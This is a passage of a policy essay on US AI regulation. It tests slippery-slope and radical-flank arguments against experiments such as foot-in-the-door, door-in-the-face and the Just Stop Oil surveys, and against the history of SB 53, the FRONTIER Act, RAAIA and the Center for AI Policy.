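In the first experiment, a caller phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, counting and classifying its products. The visit was accepted by 52.8 percent of the women he had asked to answer the soap questions, compared with 22 percent of those who had received no earlier call. The rate was 33.3 percent among women who were asked whether they would take the survey but were never given the questions, and 27.8 percent among those who had only heard the survey described.

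In the second experiment, researchers asked residents to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, other researchers, who did not know what each resident had been asked before, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for at least a week. Seventy-six percent agreed, compared with fewer than 20 percent of residents who had not been approached earlier. Among residents first asked to sign a petition or display a sign about keeping California beautiful, 47 percent agreed to the big sign.

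Macmillan Learning's reviewer was surprised that these percentages include people who refused the small request. Including them is a strength, because people who do one favour may be more obliging than others to begin with. If the psychologists had left out the refusers, they could not have separated this difference from the effect of asking.

The results are striking, but they concern individuals who each answered two requests a few days or weeks apart. A common explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. That cannot explain how a vote in California would affect a legislator in Illinois who took no part in it. The Palo Alto residents also had no lobbyist to warn them about the second request. Even among householders, the effect may not be stable. Two psychologists repeated the household-products study in Poland in 2003 and Ukraine in 2013, and Macmillan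 Learning cites their work to help explain why exact repetitions sometimes fail.

The experiments might apply to a single legislator who voted for SB 53 and then wants to look consistent, but they are poor evidence about a sequence of laws from three different legislatures.

### When a modest law makes licensing less likely

A modest law could make licensing less likely, because voters who want action on AI may lose interest once it passes. The reports that companies file under SB 53 could also make permits harder to justify if they show few serious incidents, or easier if they show many. Volokh notes that gun registration might provoke gun owners into fighting harder, or work so badly that former supporters give up on gun control. The first possibility has a parallel in New York, where an industry super PAC made Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, its first target.

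A federal law can also block later state laws directly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity and preemption among the reasons the sponsors gave for their June draft. That draft would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, presumably ruling out a state licence to train.

The FRONTIER Act might not stop states from licensing AI training. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill overrides new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. That list does not include permits, so a state could argue that Congress had left it free to license training runs, although a court might disagree. An opponent of licensing who supports the act for its preemption clause may therefore get less protection than expected.

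### From SB 53 to the FRONTIER Act

The sequence fits the prediction surprisingly well. The FRONTIER Act includes, in some form, all four things that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53: independent verification, minimum requirements for safety plans, an official who can adjust the thresholds (though only upwards), and emergency orders.

But the order of events does not show that one law caused the next. Volokh left case studies out of his main argument for this reason. England, New York City and Australia all confiscated some guns after registering them, but he thought it impossible to be sure that registration had helped to cause the confiscations. Princeton, New Jersey, looks like a stronger case. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh quotes a local health official who said in 1993 that there was no "slippery slope" from a rule about minors' access to cigarette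 machines to a ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later enacted such a ban, but attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, and the ban might have come anyway.

Illinois lawmakers also did not need SB 53 to give them the idea of audits, because SB 1047 had already included them. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Salib was answering a critic who feared that New York's bill would need more independent auditors than existed. SB 53 may still have helped Illinois by showing that a frontier law could pass. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the audits either, since Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the passage of the Illinois bill before the release of the federal draft on 4 June.

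California is the only place where the same legislature acted twice. It enacted two bills about AI auditors a year after SB 53. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the bills may not be a second step that SB 53 led to.

The rival explanation is strongest for the emergency orders. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of early June had none, and their bill of late July did. In between, the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. No modest federal AI law had come first. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the president's order of 2 June expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that it cut the government's early access to new models from the 90 days in previous drafts to 30. The same administration was blocking models within weeks,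 so a government can evidently take drastic measures without passing a modest law first.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for emergency authority before the incidents. The incidents therefore explain why two members of Congress took up the idea that summer better than they explain where it came from.

The state laws have one well-documented link to the FRONTIER Act, which is that they gave companies and lawmakers who disliked them and wanted a single standard a reason to support a federal bill. Ripon Advance reports that the sponsors' summary lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules among the bill's aims. SB 53 probably helped to bring about a federal bill in this way, which gave the sponsors a bill in which to include the emergency orders. But the bill would license auditors, not developers, so state transparency rules have helped move Congress toward a national law but not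 yet toward licensing developers.

The most direct evidence for separating the two explanations would come from a legislator who opposed audits or emergency powers in 2025, supported them in 2026 and explained why. If the legislator said SB 53 had worked well, that would favour the foot-in-the-door argument. Representative Suhas Subramanyam's request for containment language, which Kelley reported, favours the other explanation because he made it after the Hugging Face attack.

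A later bill that relied on reports filed under SB 53, or gave blocking powers to the state office that collects them, would be good evidence for Volokh's cost mechanism. Comparing states could also help. If lawmakers filed equally strict bills after July 2026 whether or not their state already had a frontier law, the incidents would be the likelier cause. The comparison would need care, because lawmakers in states that passed a law early were probably already keener on regulation. If the rules kept tightening in a year without such incidents, that would be stronger evidence for a slope than anything in 2026.

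### Opposing a law that is good in itself

Even if a modest law raises the chance of licensing, it may be worth having. Volokh asks how good the first law is, how bad the second would be, and how much the first raises the chance of the second. Suppose a legislator values a transparency law at $200 million a year and thinks licensing would cost $10 billion a year. She should oppose the transparency law if it raises the chance of licensing by more than two percentage points, since 2 percent of $10 billion is $200 million. A small increase in the chance of licensing can therefore be reason enough to oppose a modest law, as long as licensing is bad enough.

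But she has to compare this with what happens if the law fails. Volokh notes in passing that refusing A can help bring about B, for example through a backlash. If an AI system caused a disaster in a country with no AI law, a frightened legislature might go straight to permits. If defeating the transparency law would make licensing more likely on balance, she should vote for the law, and the huge harm from licensing would give her more reason to do so. So the argument depends on the direction of the law's effect on the chance of licensing as much as on the size of that effect, and the record from 2025 and 2026 does not settle the direction.

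The third premise also limits who the argument should persuade. People who think licensing would be better than no law can accept the second premise and treat it as a reason to vote for the modest law. Those who already dislike the modest law, as Chilson disliked SB 1047, don't need the argument themselves, but they use it to win over people who would accept the modest law and oppose licensing.

Salib addressed that middle group in 2025. He was sceptical of AI regulation in general but supported the RAISE Act, and he predicted that defeating such bills would bring worse law or no law. California's experience only partly supports him, because after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the state enacted the milder SB 53, which most of the earlier bill's opponents presumably preferred. Salib also thought Congress could still override bad state laws if they began to spread. Volokh objects to this kind of reassurance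 because the people who are now confident that the slide can be stopped may not be the ones who would have to stop it.

*The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* raises a different concern, that people use slippery slope arguments instead of debating the merits of the issue at hand. Volokh is more forgiving. He thinks busy people can sensibly start out opposed to even minor proposals from groups that also want major ones, unless the proposal is clearly very good. Critics used RAAIA to encourage this habit. It is a reasonable shortcut for voters with little time, but a poor one for legislators, whose staff can read the bill.

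Volokh worries more that a law most people want can fail because people fear it will lead to a second one. He suggests either a constitutional right that rules out the second law or a compromise in which neither side looks like the winner. An opponent of licensing who likes SB 53's reporting rules could ask for a clause that forbids officials to require permission before training. A later legislature could repeal the clause, but only by voting openly for licensing.

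## Do far-reaching drafts help or hurt moderate bills?

Advocates also disagree about whether a drastic proposal helps or hurts a modest bill's chances. Jason Green-Lowe wanted the Center for AI Policy to widen the range of ideas that Congress takes seriously, while the commentator Jeremiah Johnson thought RAAIA would only hurt the cause of regulation. Research on protest movements offers some support for both views. But in the experiments closest to this case, a group with a drastic aim and peaceful methods had no clear effect on support for its moderate allies.

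### Contrast and association

Sociologists call this kind of help or harm a radical flank effect, a term Herbert Haines coined in the 1980s. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, describes his concept as the helpful or harmful consequences that radicals' actions have for moderates.

A far-reaching draft can help a moderate bill by making it look mild in comparison. A legislator who reads only SB 53 might think that requiring companies to publish safety plans is a heavy burden. If she has just read RAAIA, with its permits and 25-year sentences, the same requirement looks light, and its supporters seem more like her.

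Far-reaching drafts can hurt moderate bills by association. A legislator who hears that the people behind SB 53 also like RAAIA may start to see SB 53, the milder bill, as a first step towards RAAIA. Or she may decide that everyone who worries about AI catastrophes is unreasonable and stop taking their calls.

Both can happen at once in different people, so the effect on a bill depends partly on which legislators are undecided.

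### Civil rights donors and a blocked motorway

Haines tested the idea in a 1984 article by analysing the funding of major American civil rights organisations. Morgan reports that in a later book Haines counted gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines saw no general backlash and found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP as black radicals became more prominent in the 1960s.

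Donations are a fairly objective measure, but many other things changed in the 1960s, and a donor may have given to the NAACP because of a march or a speech by the president. Cause and effect could also run the other way. A group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

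*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on a British protest, comes closer to showing cause and effect because it compares opinion just before and just after the protest. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterwards. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

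The United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight and may explain part of the rise. The survey also asked about both groups together, which could have sharpened the contrast between them.

People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, their support fell slightly, though Social Change Lab could not rule out chance. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among Friends of the Earth sympathisers. A better opinion of the group backing a bill may therefore not win votes for it.

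Other experiments have given less encouraging or mixed results:

- Across six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, extreme protest made people identify less with the movement, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*.
- Two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that extreme climate protests could turn people against the activists. They found no evidence of harm to the wider movement (Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025)).
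- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, got mixed results from two experiments with fake newspaper articles, one about a British campaign over university catering and one about fracking in America.

Radicals who use extreme tactics usually damage their own reputation. What they do to moderates is less predictable.

### A drastic aim without drastic tactics

The Center for AI Policy made far-reaching demands in RAAIA, but it promoted the bill through meetings, briefings and press releases, not disruptive protest. Most studies of radical flanks are of little use for understanding such a case, because the radicals in them have both unusual aims and unusual tactics.

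Simpson and colleagues separated the effects of a group's demands from those of its tactics. In their second experiment, about 1,650 people read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, while others read that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Some read that its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that they damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated it. The table gives average support for the moderate group, apparently on a 100-point scale.

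| | Climate Action Today was peaceful | Climate Action Today used violence and damaged property |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted a 15-year phase-out | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| It wanted to end fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points on average, a small effect of roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. The first experiment, on animal rights, found an effect of the same size. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and people then identified with them more.

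The drastic aim had no detectable effect. When Climate Action Today was peaceful, support for the moderates was less than two points higher when it made the more extreme demand, a difference that could easily be chance. If the four groups of participants were about equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of two points to a gain of five or six. The experiment gives no sign that drastic aims reduce support for moderates, but it doesn't prove that they are harmless. In the animal rights experiment, a drastic aim made people identify slightly more with the moderate group but did not increase their support for it.

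A drastic aim did reduce support for the group that held it. In the first experiment, support for the animal rights group averaged 4.46 when it wanted to improve farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want, since groups word their aims carefully. Legislators may be different, because they and their staff read proposals for a living and can learn more about a group's aims from a full statute with prison terms than from a mission statement.

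In one well-known study, a drastic demand does seem to have helped milder proposals. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analysed some 42,000 American news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015, when the activist Bill McKibben and his group, 350.org, were pressing universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Few universities did so at first, but milder ideas that had been on the margins of the debate, such as a carbon tax, received more attention and more respectful treatment in the press. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have raised interest in carbon taxes. McKibben's campaign also had students protesting on hundreds of campuses, whereas RAAIA drew a few news stories and some angry posts.

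### Asking for too much first

Negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get, and psychologists call one version of this the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues stopped students on a university campus and asked them to counsel young offenders for two hours a week, unpaid, for at least two years. Everyone refused. The same researcher then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. Only 17 percent agreed when the zoo trip was the sole request. When the researcher described the two-year commitment but requested only the zoo trip, 25 percent agreed.

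Cialdini's explanation is that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own. In a second experiment, he had a different person make the smaller request, and only about 10 percent agreed, compared with 56 percent when the same person made both. When students were asked only about the zoo trip, 32 percent agreed, so the first person's request may have made them less likely to agree to the second person's, though with about 20 students in each group this could be chance. In a third experiment, the first request was no bigger than the second, and people agreed no more often than if they had heard just one, which showed that asking twice is not enough either.

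RAAIA could not have helped SB 1047 in this way. The Center for AI Policy made the large request to Congress, while Scott Wiener made the smaller one to the California legislature, so his request was not a concession. The technique better fits the Center for AI Policy's own requests to Congress, for a licensing agency in April 2024 and for three small measures in July. But congressional staff had three months to forget the first request, and the group explained the smaller one by the election calendar. Staff also turn down lobbyists every day and probably feel less guilty about it than a student who has just refused to help young offenders.

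### What RAAIA did to milder bills

In the clearest attempt at association, Neil Chilson attacked SB 1047 in Reason by pairing it with RAAIA. Simpson and colleagues had warned of this tactic two years earlier. They expected a radical flank to help moderates less, and perhaps even harm them, if opponents could persuade the public that radicals and moderates were really one group, whether or not that was true. Chilson's article shows that an opponent tried this, but not that SB 1047 lost any votes as a result. In 2025 and 2026, David Sacks and others who wanted to discredit the safety movement mostly pointed to its donors instead.

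Moderates can also contrast themselves with radicals. Simpson and colleagues thought that a moderate group might gain more if it openly distanced itself from the radicals. Wiener did something like this in a May 2024 open letter, where he listed requiring a state licence before release among the ideas he had rejected. Brendan Steinhauser did it in 2026, when he called for a more measured approach than Sanders and Casar's ban. Neither man named RAAIA. Their statements show that moderates find this contrast useful, but not that it persuaded anyone.

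A better test of association is whether sponsors of moderate bills avoided the Center for AI Policy, and some did not. Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices quoted the group's support in press releases for their bills, and the House Science Committee listed it beside Google and OpenAI as a supporter of a research centre. He also said three offices had accepted the group's edits to draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He would not name those offices, so outsiders cannot check this, and none of the three bills passed. These offices may also have been friendlier than most. Still, a sponsor who thought association with the group would hurt a bill would probably not have quoted its support in a press release.

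The Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as a supporter of one moderate bill, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. The bill would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe was amazed that no other group had endorsed it. Such a bill benefits little from the contrast between radical and moderate groups, since no moderate group has endorsed it.

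Both effects also require people to have heard of the radicals. In the British survey, 92 percent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. RAAIA was known mainly to congressional staff, lobbyists and readers of a few magazines and forums, so it could hardly have changed public opinion in either direction. If it had any effect, it was in a few hundred offices, where a single conversation could matter more than the average effects measured in experiments.

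### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By January 2025 it had a staff of ten, and by May it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It needed about $1.6 million a year. Public First later spent about nine times that amount on Alex Bores's primary alone.

Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 donors had sometimes promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and that his main difficulty was finding staff. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. When he appealed for help in May, it had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs. The group had closed by the autumn.

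Green-Lowe's account of his strategy suggests that he did not see his own proposals as the extreme end of the debate. He wrote that talk of a ban or a pause on superintelligence research brought "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talk of mandatory audits got him invited back. He therefore pushed for the strictest law that congressional staff would still discuss, and hoped to have it ready when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act. He thought the safety movement had wasted such a chance in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed but advocates had no bill to offer.

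He also described RAIA, with its private auditors, as "more Republican-friendly" than RAAIA. RAIA would have required reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, whereas RAAIA's registry would have covered single chips. The group had evidently moved somewhat towards its critics, or at least towards the Republicans, who had just won the election.

Eight funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had turned the group down. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor use of money. None of these reasons implies that they thought its bill was too extreme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute very probably didn't, since it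 wants far stricter limits.

Several people suggested other explanations:

- Green-Lowe thought that funders had read too much into the departure of a co-founder, Thomas Larsen, who had left in 2024, in his view mostly for private reasons.
- In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his summary of seven posts on the subject, he blamed funders who were mostly academic researchers and judged grants too informally. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be the other way round.
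- A commenter who worked in government relations pointed to press coverage that tied safety groups to their wealthy backers, which may have made donors nervous about supporting work in Washington.
- Another commenter wondered whether donors with investments in AI companies were reluctant to pay for anything that would slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had mattered.

The group had also made mistakes. It had hired quickly, some employees were in jobs that did not suit them, and the staff disagreed about its direction.

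Replies to *Please Donate to CAIP* on one forum were divided. One reader gave $10,000 and another $30,000, together enough to run the group for about nine days. The first donor guessed that larger funders were too timid about politics. A sceptic replied that when every major funder has declined, they probably know something that small donors don't and have good reasons not to publish it. Manifund, a donation platform that Green-Lowe had listed among those that turned him down, said it had never spoken with the group and was happy to forward donations to it.

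If the press coverage did frighten donors, association hurt the Center for AI Policy by reducing its income, not its votes in Congress. That would be nearly the opposite of what Haines found, although the donors he studied were mostly outsiders deciding whether to support a movement, while Green-Lowe was asking people who already belonged to one. Moderate groups did receive much more money in 2026, as Haines's theory would predict, but they had a more obvious reason to raise it, because they now faced Leading the Future.

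### Should advocates ask for less?

Safety advocates debated this in terms of the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians will take seriously at a given time. In *tlevin's shortform*, part of an online debate, tlevin thought his colleagues relied on the idea too much. A drastic proposal can make the people who propose it and their allies look unreasonable to officials who have little time and judge by reputation. He thought a new agency to license training runs was both outside the window and complicated. Small wins, however, can make later measures easier. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some developers to report to the government, which gave officials an office and a routine that Congress could expand.

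Opponents of licensing fear the same mechanism when they warn about modest laws. If tlevin is right, they should worry more about SB 53 than about RAAIA.

Others in the debate disagreed. One, with long experience in Washington, replied that Congress now passes few bills and those tend to be large, so small requests have no great advantage. Another had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who did not understand how Congress works, but nobody complained about radical ideas. This evidence is informal, and policymakers may have been too polite to complain about radical ideas to an advocate, but it is more direct than evidence from a motorway protest.

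Gabriel Alfour, who devised a lobbying plan for ControlAI, argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers had never heard of extinction risk from superintelligence. In his view, advocates worry about respectability when their real problem is that nobody has told policymakers about the risk. If so, a far-reaching proposal could help a milder bill just by raising the subject, even if the milder bill gains nothing from the contrast.

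One extreme idea tlevin regularly heard was "bombing datacenters", which he connected with a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to enforce an international ban by air strike. The phrase sometimes seemed to make milder ideas sound reasonable, but at other times people used it as proof that "doomers" want crazy things. tlevin asked for systematic evidence on which effect is larger.

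Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI bills that tests this. A researcher could show one group a summary of SB 53 alone, a second group the same summary after RAAIA, and a third group both texts with a claim that the same people support them. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the climate experiment, the study would need about 800 people per group. Congress has only 535 members, so the study could measure the opinions of voters but not those of the legislators who decide whether a bill passes.
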